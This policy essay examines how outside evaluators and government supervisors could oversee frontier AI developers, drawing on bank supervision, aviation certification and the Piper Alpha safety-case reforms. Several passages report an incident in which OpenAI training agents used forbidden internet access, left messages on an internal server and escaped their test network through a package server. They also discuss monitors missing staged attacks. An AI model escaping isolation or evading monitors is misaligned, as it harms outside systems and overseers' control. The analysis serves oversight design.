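Even an evaluator with excellent access could fail to inform the public if the developer controlled its report. Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

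In private, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch evaluators as they worked. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

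Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

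Not every existing arrangement offered that last assurance. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on their test of its monitoring in July and August, and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, CNA reported, though they expected more openness in future. Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, are clearer. The company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

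Developers are right that some facts should stay secret, at least for a while. Publishing an unfixed flaw in a monitor would help an attacker, and might help an AI agent that can read the report. Security researchers commonly handle this by telling the company first and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days. This gives the company time to fix the flaw without letting it suppress the finding. A right to redact "non-public information" is much broader, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

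Pressure can affect a report even when the developer removes nothing. METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's feedback on their report about the Hugging Face incident led them to change its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings and said that the redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But The Indian Express reported that they also acknowledged worrying about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls. An evaluator that needs the next invitation has a reason to soften its report, and no contract term would have caught this. METR and Redwood deserve credit for disclosing it.

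### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. At the start of October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety or alignment. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first reports did not identify the organisation or the information, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

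Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

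Balesni said managers had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He thought they were implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that the dismissals would discourage other employees from raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

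OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. A research leader wrote in a memo to staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping the promise to embed outside assessors.

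Nobody outside the company can tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish for legal reasons, and an employer is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets. Either way, other engineers who read that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to METR, without reading what he said, cannot know what is safe to say. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The approved lists in the November contracts provide some clarity, but they do so by reducing the number of people who may speak.

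California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a danger to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators among these recipients. A legislature that wanted embedded assessment to work could add them, at least for conversations within the assessment's agreed scope.

### Accenture at Anthropic

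Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the company's first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will lead the work. It will attack models to expose their flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of work. Anthropic added that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Financial audit rules likewise leave responsibility with managers.

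Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, but says the money should in the long term come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on evaluators' independence. They wanted to exclude any evaluator with "other significant commercial business" with a frontier AI company, or whose pay depends on what it finds.

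Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition about other business. In December 2025, it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model. A damaging report on Claude's safety could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. SEC rules generally forbid an auditor from having this kind of direct business relationship with its client.

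Dependence on Anthropic's fees is a smaller worry for Accenture as a whole than for Faculty. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Faculty is much smaller, and the same sum could be a large part of its income. Its finances matter more than the group's because the people who write the reports work there.

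One argument for choosing a large consulting company like Accenture anyway is that it can recruit and train enough evaluators to work on site at every frontier AI developer, which the existing nonprofits cannot. Evaluators can face doubts about their independence even when AI companies don't pay them. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

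### Auditors assigned at random in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a study of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different system.

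Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors then repeated some of these auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

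Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the comparison measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the plant was not paying them, so differences in honesty between firms do not fully explain the false reports.

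The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of being fined or closed by the regulator if auditors reported honest readings.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the pay for accuracy. Inspectors could also get a true figure by putting a probe in the same chimney, whereas AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its developer. A similar check may be possible for monitors, since a central body could plant a known number of faults in a test system and pay evaluators partly according to how many they found.

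A central pool is the easiest part to copy, and Anthropic says it wants one. Random assignment is harder because there are so few qualified evaluators, but a public body could still choose among three or four and give the developer a say only on security. Neither change would produce an improvement comparable to Gujarat's fall in pollution unless someone could act on a bad report, as the regulator there could.

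### Boeing employees as the government's inspectors

American aviation regulators went further than letting companies hire their auditors and let manufacturers' own employees do much of the certifying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design, but the law allows it to delegate the detailed work. The agency used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, and these engineers reported to FAA staff. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed these representatives itself, as well as paying their salaries.

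The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates certification work to the manufacturer. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

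In September 2020, the transport committee of the House of Representatives reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

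The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the representatives who answered, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These experienced engineers had a legal duty to the government and the access and expertise that outside evaluators of AI lack, but their managers at Boeing controlled their careers.

The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more FAA employees and $1.8 billion. American aviation had also become very safe during decades of delegation. Congress therefore kept the system but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each representative, and managers who interfere with a representative's work face fines.

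An AI regulator modeled on the FAA, as Amodei proposed in June 2026, would face the same staff shortage. It would probably ask developers' employees to run many of the required tests, since they know the models and already have the equipment. The 2020 reforms suggest that the regulator should at least approve those employees, speak to them without their managers present and repeat some of their tests.

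### What internal auditors can replace

A developer can make its own checks more independent without using outside auditors. Large companies commonly have an internal audit team that checks whether the company manages its risks as it claims. The head of the team reports to the board's audit committee as well as to the executives whose work the team examines. Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that such a team could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from worried employees.

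Internal auditors avoid several problems that arose under the 2026 contracts. They can read Slack, talk to anyone and examine a model's architecture without passing secrets to a competitor. They can also check every week whether flagged actions reach a reviewer, which would be a poor use of METR's time. An outside evaluator could then repeat a sample of their tests and concentrate on the hardest questions. Financial auditors may use internal auditors' work in this way, but they remain responsible for their own opinion and are expected to do more of the checking themselves where the risk is high.

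The best-known example of what an internal team can achieve comes from the telecommunications company WorldCom. In 2002, its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. When the chief financial officer asked Cooper to postpone the audit, she went to the head of the board's audit committee instead. Within weeks, the board had dismissed the chief financial officer and disclosed $3.8 billion of false accounting.

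Cooper succeeded because she could bypass an executive and report to directors who were willing to act. If they had kept quiet, her job would have given her no power to inform the public, and the company could have dismissed her. An internal auditor at an AI developer would be in the same position. The auditor could tell the board that a monitor does not work, but outsiders would have only the company's word that the auditor had checked it.

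## Supervisory advice that works as an order

A bank's internal auditors know that government examiners will read their reports and may repeat some of their work. The examiners also advise the bank's managers, who usually follow the advice even when no law requires it. Some researchers want governments to oversee frontier AI developers in the same way.

### How examiners supervise an American bank

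Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Much of their work concerns practices that no rule mentions. A bank's published accounts show how much it has lent against offices and shops, but not how carefully it chose the borrowers. Examiners can find out by reading the loan files, testing the bank's risk models and questioning its staff. They visit small banks periodically, while a dedicated team of examiners monitors each of the largest banks all year.

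The examiners rate the bank about once a year. The usual scale, CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each, and also on its overall condition. The scores are confidential, and the bank may not publish them.

If examiners find a weakness, they can send the bank a written notice called a "matter requiring attention", or MRA. The bank's managers normally respond with a plan and a date for fixing it, and the examiners later check the fix. If the weakness remains, their agency can negotiate an informal agreement or issue a formal order. It can also fine the bank or remove its officials. In extreme cases, it can close the bank or end its deposit insurance.

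Congress created most of the middle steps only in 1966 and 1978. Before then, examiners often had to rely on the threat of a penalty too drastic to use, according to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* by Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who spent years overseeing supervision at the Federal Reserve.

### Why banks obey findings that have no legal force

An MRA carries no immediate penalty, but examiners can take an uncorrected one into account in the bank's next rating, and a poor rating has legal consequences. The bank pays more for deposit insurance and may need permission to change its directors or senior managers. A financial group can own both a commercial bank and an investment bank only if its banks have an overall rating of 1 or 2.

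Bank mergers also need the agencies' approval, which the agencies can refuse if they doubt the quality of management. Tarullo notes that banks may address examiners' concerns much more diligently around the time of a merger application, because delay can be costly.

Suppose examiners advise a bank to have its risk committee meet every month instead of every quarter. A bank with no plans to expand can argue the point for a year, but one whose merger agreement lapses in six months has little real choice and will probably change the schedule at once.

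Advice works much less well when the adviser controls nothing that a bank wants. In the 1920s, Montagu Norman, Governor of the Bank of England, thought Barclays and Lloyds had endangered themselves by buying businesses overseas. He could not force them to sell. According to *Clinical supervision* (Woods, 2026), he denied the overseas businesses access to the Bank's facilities, but this had little immediate effect.

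Woods, who heads the Bank of England's supervisory arm, compares a supervisor to a doctor. A doctor may diagnose an illness and prescribe treatment but should not tell a patient which car to buy, and a supervisor should likewise stay out of a bank's day-to-day commercial management. The comparison makes the relationship sound more voluntary than it is, since a patient can ignore a doctor or find another one. Woods acknowledges this by also comparing supervisors to public health officials, who can compel people in order to protect others.

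### When examiners ask for too much

Banks complain that examiners second-guess managers on matters that could hardly make a bank insolvent. Tarullo partly agrees. He thinks examiners sometimes issue MRAs on minor points to show their superiors that they are paying attention. They may also press a bank to adopt a supposed best practice when its own procedure controls the risk just as well. The examiner is then prescribing a method while appearing only to comment on a weakness.

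Supporters of recent reforms told the agencies that many findings concern non-financial matters and that bank employees spend more and more time on them. One supporter argued that policy had moved from public rulemaking to private negotiation with individual banks, according to the Federal Register (2026). Outsiders can't easily check how common such findings are, because they are secret. Conti-Brown and Vanatta observe that American supervisors have exercised discretion mostly in secret, and with few restrictions, for more than 160 years.

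### When examiners see danger and wait

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and it quadrupled in size within a few years. By the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve raised rates sharply in 2022. By then, the bank had given up its protection against higher rates, and it had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed.

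Its capital nevertheless looked sound. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors suffer any. In simplified form, the rules require capital of at least 8% of the bank's assets, after the amount of each kind of asset is multiplied by a weight for its risk. Ordinary business loans have a weight of 1, so $100 million of them requires $8 million of capital. US government bonds have a weight of 0 and require none, because the government is very unlikely to default.

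That weight did not account for rising interest rates. A bank of this size also did not have to deduct the fall in its bonds' value from its capital unless it sold them. Silicon Valley Bank reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in April 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noted shortcomings in its management of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. Supervisors also spent about seven months on an informal enforcement agreement that was still unfinished when the bank collapsed.

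The supervisors had missed chances to act faster. When the bank's own models gave unfavourable results, its managers changed the assumptions instead of the bank's practices. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning. In July 2022, the bank held fewer liquid assets than its internal stress test required. The supervisors seem to have accepted the managers' explanation that the shortfall was "operational" and not real, and they took no action.

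On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning.

The examiners had 31 findings open, but a long list of problems does not show managers which one could destroy the bank, and it may have made the dangerous ones easier to overlook. Tarullo concludes that supervisors concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing liquidity and did not look closely enough at how little liquidity it had.

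### Why the same agency can do both

Tarullo traces the two complaints partly to the same cause, though they sound contradictory. Agency leaders can't watch every examiner, so they set priorities, which accumulate into a checklist. Examiners who work through the checklist are safe from criticism even if the bank later fails for some other reason. If they neglect it to pursue a hunch, they risk a reprimand now to perhaps prevent a failure that will probably never happen. Examiners therefore press banks hard on listed items, including trivial ones, and may miss dangers that aren't on the list.

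Examiners also lose authority if their superiors overrule them, because a bank that learns of it may ignore the examiners next time. Examiners may then hesitate to propose enforcement. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about these incentives over the years. He calls his inquiry unscientific, but says their answers generally fit this account.

Supervisors face political pressure to be lenient in good times. In 2006, the agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many with heavy losses on such loans. Banks notice excessive demands and can complain about them, but the public rarely learns when examiners fail to make a demand they should have made.

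Bank failures give a biased picture of supervision because nobody notices when an examiner's warning saves a bank. Tarullo says broader statistical studies, taken together, suggest supervision has made banks safer. He questions whether it works well enough to catch serious dangers at banks that comply with the rules.

### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the agencies began directing examiners to focus less on procedures and documents and more on "material financial risk", roughly the risk of serious losses. The Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. It also changed its ratings so that a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity could count as "well managed" despite a deficient score for governance and controls.

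The OCC and FDIC completed a joint rule on 27 August 2026 that took effect on 2 November. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve did not join but adopted comparable standards through guidance. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) describes the four kinds of communication that the rule separates. In the table, an imprudent practice is one "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation".

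| Communication | When the agency may use it | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement action over an unsafe or unsound practice | An imprudent practice has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk | Comply with the order |
| MRA | An imprudent practice has done material harm or could reasonably be expected to, or the bank has broken a banking law | Address the finding |
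| Other violation | The bank has broken the law, but the agency chooses neither of the measures above | Correct the violation |
| Supervisory observation | The examiner sees a weakness too small for an MRA | Nothing; managers decide |

The threshold for a matter requiring attention (MRA) is lower than for an enforcement action, so that examiners can still intervene before serious harm is likely. It is even lower for larger, more complex or otherwise riskier banks. Examiners must tell the bank the basis for each MRA. The OCC published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

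A separate category for observations directly addresses the problem of advice that works as an order. An examiner can now suggest monthly committee meetings without requiring the bank to present the suggestion to its board. But the same examiner may help set the bank's next rating, and a cautious manager may still follow every suggestion. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision*, which is favourable to the rule, calls MRAs "nonbinding but influential". Observations could become influential in the same way. The paper also predicts that the reform's success will depend on how the agencies apply it.

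The agencies argue that the rule focuses attention on the risks that destroy banks and gives managers more freedom in daily decisions. They cite Silicon Valley Bank to show why this is necessary. Opponents reply that weak procedures are often the first sign of later losses, and that banks may now improve their short-term results by neglecting their controls. The agencies answer that the first claim does not match their experience, and that examiners can still act on a faulty procedure if it meets the new standard for intervening. Tarullo agrees that examiners sometimes overreach but calls the exclusive focus on material financial risk "badly misguided".

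The failure of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports both sides. Its examiners paid too much attention to procedures, as the agencies say, but the vacant risk post and the altered models were also failures of procedure, and they were visible before the bank's losses became obvious. Under the rule, an examiner who objected to the models in 2021, when rates were near zero, would have to argue that a steep rise in rates was reasonably foreseeable. The rule also does more to limit excessive demands than to prevent delay. The OCC's summary mentions no deadline for escalating findings that a bank has not resolved.

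Copying the new standard into AI oversight would cause a problem, because many early warnings at a developer concern procedure. When an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages on an internal server in May 2026, nobody outside the company was known to have been harmed. An examiner could reasonably have issued a finding about the agents' forbidden internet access, but might have recorded the poor communication between OpenAI's teams only as an observation, even though it helped cause the Hugging Face break-in.

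### Wills's case for supervising AI developers

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes a system close to bank supervision. A legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Government supervisors would receive regular reports and could ask for more information, interview staff and observe internal meetings. At first, they might mainly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

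If using chips required a licence, a developer that had spent billions of dollars on them would have a strong reason to follow even a supervisor's casual suggestions to avoid losing that licence. The supervisor might then direct monitoring, staffing and training without ever issuing an order.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise an industry only when no other form of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions.

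#### Could ordinary rules do the job?

Wills argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and that lawsuits are a poor remedy for harm to a whole society. Supervisors could watch for risks that are still speculative and postpone strict rules until the evidence justified them. They could also learn about models a company uses only internally.

Another reason banks need supervisors, Woods suggests, is that a deposit is a claim on the bank itself, so a customer's money is safe only if the bank is healthy. A food inspector, by contrast, can often judge a product without considering the maker's finances. Many AI products can be judged the same way, but an inspector who examined only products would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which came from internal tests.

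Bank capital rules already reflect a political choice about how much risk society will accept in return for more lending, whereas AI supervisors would have no such choice to guide them. Tarullo thinks bank supervisors should protect that choice by looking for ways banks comply with the rules while defeating their purpose. For instance, an early version of the rules required no capital for credit lines of up to a year, so banks offered many that lasted just under a year. He does not want supervisors to raise the requirements by stealth.

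No comparable number exists for AI. The computing used in training measures a model's scale, not how dangerous it is. A monitor that catches 95 of 100 staged attacks may still miss the one method a real agent would use. Evaluators cannot combine such results to show that a developer has a safety margin of 8%, or any other figure.

This gap makes ordinary rules harder to write, which supports Wills's claim that supervision is necessary, but it also makes supervision harder to restrain. American examiners supervised banks for more than a century before the first binding capital rule in 1985, so supervision does not require such a measure. But during that time, as Tarullo points out, they effectively decided how much risk society would take, one bank at a time. AI supervisors would make similar decisions about safety, and a developer would have no agreed standard for showing that a demand was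 excessive.

#### Is the goal worth the discretion?

Wills thinks AI could do immense harm, and few people who agree would object to giving officials some discretion. The harder issue is who will influence those officials. Woods thinks the risk of capture is unusually high in banking, because supervisors work closely with able executives and both sides want the bank to do well. Tarullo is less worried that examiners go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there, since a bank has reason to hire rigorous people. This argument may be weaker for AI, because an engineer who leaves the supervisor would have only a handful of frontier developers to choose from.

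Politicians could also use the supervisor's discretion for their own ends. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to the OCC and FDIC as well, though probably not to the Federal Reserve. If the head of an AI supervisor could be dismissed for displeasing the White House, the agency might spare a favoured company or punish a critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell either decision from an honest judgement about safety.

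The American government has already put this kind of pressure on AI developers without any system of supervision. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), informal negotiations ended both restrictions. This weakens the objection that supervision would introduce arbitrary power, since the government already has that power. A statute could at least require officials to explain how they use it.

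The government guarantee that Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe in banking is another reason for supervisory discretion, since a government that intervenes in a bank is protecting its own commitments. AI developers have no such guarantee, but the government still has a stake because the public would bear much of the cost of a disaster larger than a developer could pay for.

#### Would supervisors know enough?

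Supervision is most likely to fail for lack of expertise. The FDIC's review of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, described the agency's trouble filling the team that supervised the bank and a shortage of relevant experience. The banking agencies had well over a century of practice and did not depend on Congress for their annual budgets. A new AI agency would lack that experience, and it would also lack that financial independence unless Congress gave it a secure source of money.

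Wills hopes to attract engineers by offering them the chance to do public service and have real authority, even if the government can't match their salaries. That might work for a few dozen people, and supervising a few companies would not require thousands. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors missed the danger even in ordinary bonds, and these engineers would have to judge systems that change every month.

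Supervisors could rely on outside evaluators for some of the technical work. If METR found a gap in a monitor, for example, the supervisor could require the developer to close it. But METR's recommendations would then be backed by the supervisor's licensing power, and engineers who now speak to METR's staff as colleagues might begin to treat them as inspectors.

This supports a narrower version of Wills's argument than he proposes. A small agency could realistically check whether a developer investigates warnings and repairs known faults. Judging whether one training method is safer than another would be much harder, so the agency's advice on such questions should carry less weight.

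### An industry body under government supervision

Thomas would address the shortage of expertise by giving most of the work to a private organisation. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers must join and fund it, and its rules bind them like law. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed similar bodies for AI in mid-2026. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

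In Thomas's design, every developer of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to follow the body's rules. Technical staff at the body would draft the rules, and separate enforcement staff would examine training and monitoring as well as finished models. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, making it less dependent on any single developer. It could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Thomas doubts Congress would allow a government agency to do.

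The government supervisor would approve the body's rules. It could also demand a new rule by a deadline and write one itself if the body failed to respond adequately. Thomas would build this supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models by agreement. A developer could appeal an enforcement decision to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

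Independent board members would outnumber industry representatives by two or three, but each new independent member would need majority support from each group. Thomas wants members whom both sides respect, yet this would let the companies block anyone they expected to be strict. Thomas argues that companies will want their rivals examined closely. That is plausible when a rule burdens one company more than the rest, but less so when they all dislike it. A few AI companies could also agree among themselves far more easily than the more than 3,000 firms with varied interests that FINRA oversees.

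Advice from a private supervisory body could also work as an order. Its examiners could recommend a particular monitor to a developer whose next model needed the body's approval. They might know more about monitors than government officials and so give better advice, but the developer would feel the same pressure to take it.

### Keeping advice optional

A supervisor could reduce that pressure by putting every finding in writing, with reasons. For example, it could explain that a developer's monitor missed 12 of 40 staged password thefts because it does not read commands sent through one tool, then set a date for closing the gap and let the developer's engineers decide how. A finding that said only "Improve agent monitoring in line with best practice" would leave the developer guessing what would satisfy the examiner. The examiner would list any other suggestions under a separate heading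 as observations. The law should bar the supervisor from holding a rejected observation against the developer at licence renewal.

Each finding should also explain how the weakness could lead to a harm that the legislature has named. This would help prevent supervision from gradually expanding, which Wills lists among its dangers. Harm needs a careful definition, because California's threshold for catastrophic risk might exclude the early signs of an incident like the one in July. A legislature could also name the loss of control over agents that can reach outside systems, which examiners can detect before anyone knows how much damage will follow.

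A developer that disagrees with a finding needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the examiner who wrote it. American banks have long had this right but seldom use it, partly because they expect to face the same examiners again. An AI developer would have similar fears, especially if it had only one supervisor. It would help to have a separate panel decide appeals within a few weeks, and to let the developer continue its work in the meantime unless the supervisor can show an urgent danger.

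Publishing the supervisor's findings would let outsiders judge whether it asks for too much or too little. Immediate publication could reveal faults that an attacker might exploit, so the supervisor could wait until the developer had repaired them, or for a fixed period such as a year. Tarullo warns that examiners who expect publication may give their advice orally instead. He also notes that published findings cannot reveal what examiners missed.

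Banking has a partial remedy for supervisory lapses. When a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must investigate how the agency supervised the bank and publish a report. Requiring a similar investigation after a serious AI incident would show what the supervisor knew and when.

These limits mainly protect developers from excessive demands, and they could make a timid supervisor even slower to act. Tarullo sees some value in a fixed procedure for escalating requests, with named officials and deadlines. If a developer had not resolved a serious finding on time, the official responsible would have to order a repair, grant an extension or withdraw the finding, and record the reason. The developer would then know whether it was still free to refuse.

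## Rules about results and rules about methods

A supervisor can tell one developer to close a gap in its monitor by a set date and leave the repair to the engineers. Legislators writing rules for every developer can similarly require a result, for instance that agents in training never reach outside computers. They can require each developer to argue in writing, with evidence, that it will achieve that result. Or they can prescribe the method, such as a particular way of isolating the agents.

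Engineers call a written argument for a system's safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument applies only to that context, so a case for running agents on a sealed network would not justify giving the same agents access to customers' email.

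### One safeguard in three forms

The table applies each form to the safeguard that failed before the Hugging Face break-in, the isolation of agents from outside computers.

| Form | The rule | What an overseer checks | Who is responsible if agents escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | No agent in training may reach a computer outside the test network | Whether any agent got out | The developer, however careful it was |
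| Safety case | Before a run, the developer must show a regulator why its agents cannot get out, and then do what the document describes | The argument and evidence, then whether practice matches them | The developer; the regulator shares the blame if it accepted an argument with a visible flaw |
| Method | Every agent must run in its own virtual machine, with no direct internet connection | Whether engineers set up the machines as described | The rule-maker if the developer complied; otherwise the developer |

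Sean Heelan, a security researcher, favours a rule about results. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he argues that developers should train agents only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. He thinks it is the developers' problem if that guarantee is hard to give.

Such a rule is simple, but an overseer learns that a developer has broken it only after agents have escaped. Testing beforehand gives limited assurance. If n independent trials produce no escape, the true escape rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1 agent in 10,000 would escape therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an escape, and at that rate a run with 50,000 agents could still produce five escapes. The calculation also assumes that agents act independently, but in July a route that one agent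 found soon reached others through their message board.

Rules about methods are the easiest to check, and inspectors need little knowledge of AI to check them. But OpenAI's agents got out through an internal package server, so the company might have complied with a ban on direct connections and could then have blamed the rule for the escape.

A safety case would have required OpenAI to list the routes out of the test network and explain why agents could not use them. Its engineers might have overlooked the package server, but a reviewer could have noticed that it was missing from the list.

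### Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's report

Britain moved its offshore oil industry from detailed rules to safety cases after a disaster on Piper Alpha, Occidental Petroleum's platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and closed the opening with a temporary cover. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump when another pump failed. The cover leaked, and the resulting explosion and fires killed 167 people.

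The platform's fire walls could resist only flames, and the first explosion broke through them. An inspector from the Department of Energy had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 that the inspections had been superficial. He also thought that many of the regulations imposed solutions where they should have set objectives, and that some were outdated by new technology. The night shift had depended on permits and handovers to learn what equipment other workers had taken apart. An inspector could check every piece of equipment against the regulations without discovering that the permit and handover system did not work.

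Cullen recommended that the operator of every installation submit a safety case to the regulator. The operator would have to show that it had a working system for managing safety, had identified and controlled the major hazards, and had provided a refuge where people could survive a fire until they escaped. The government moved oversight from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Regulations that took effect in 1993 made it illegal, after a transition period, to operate an installation unless the executive had accepted its safety case.

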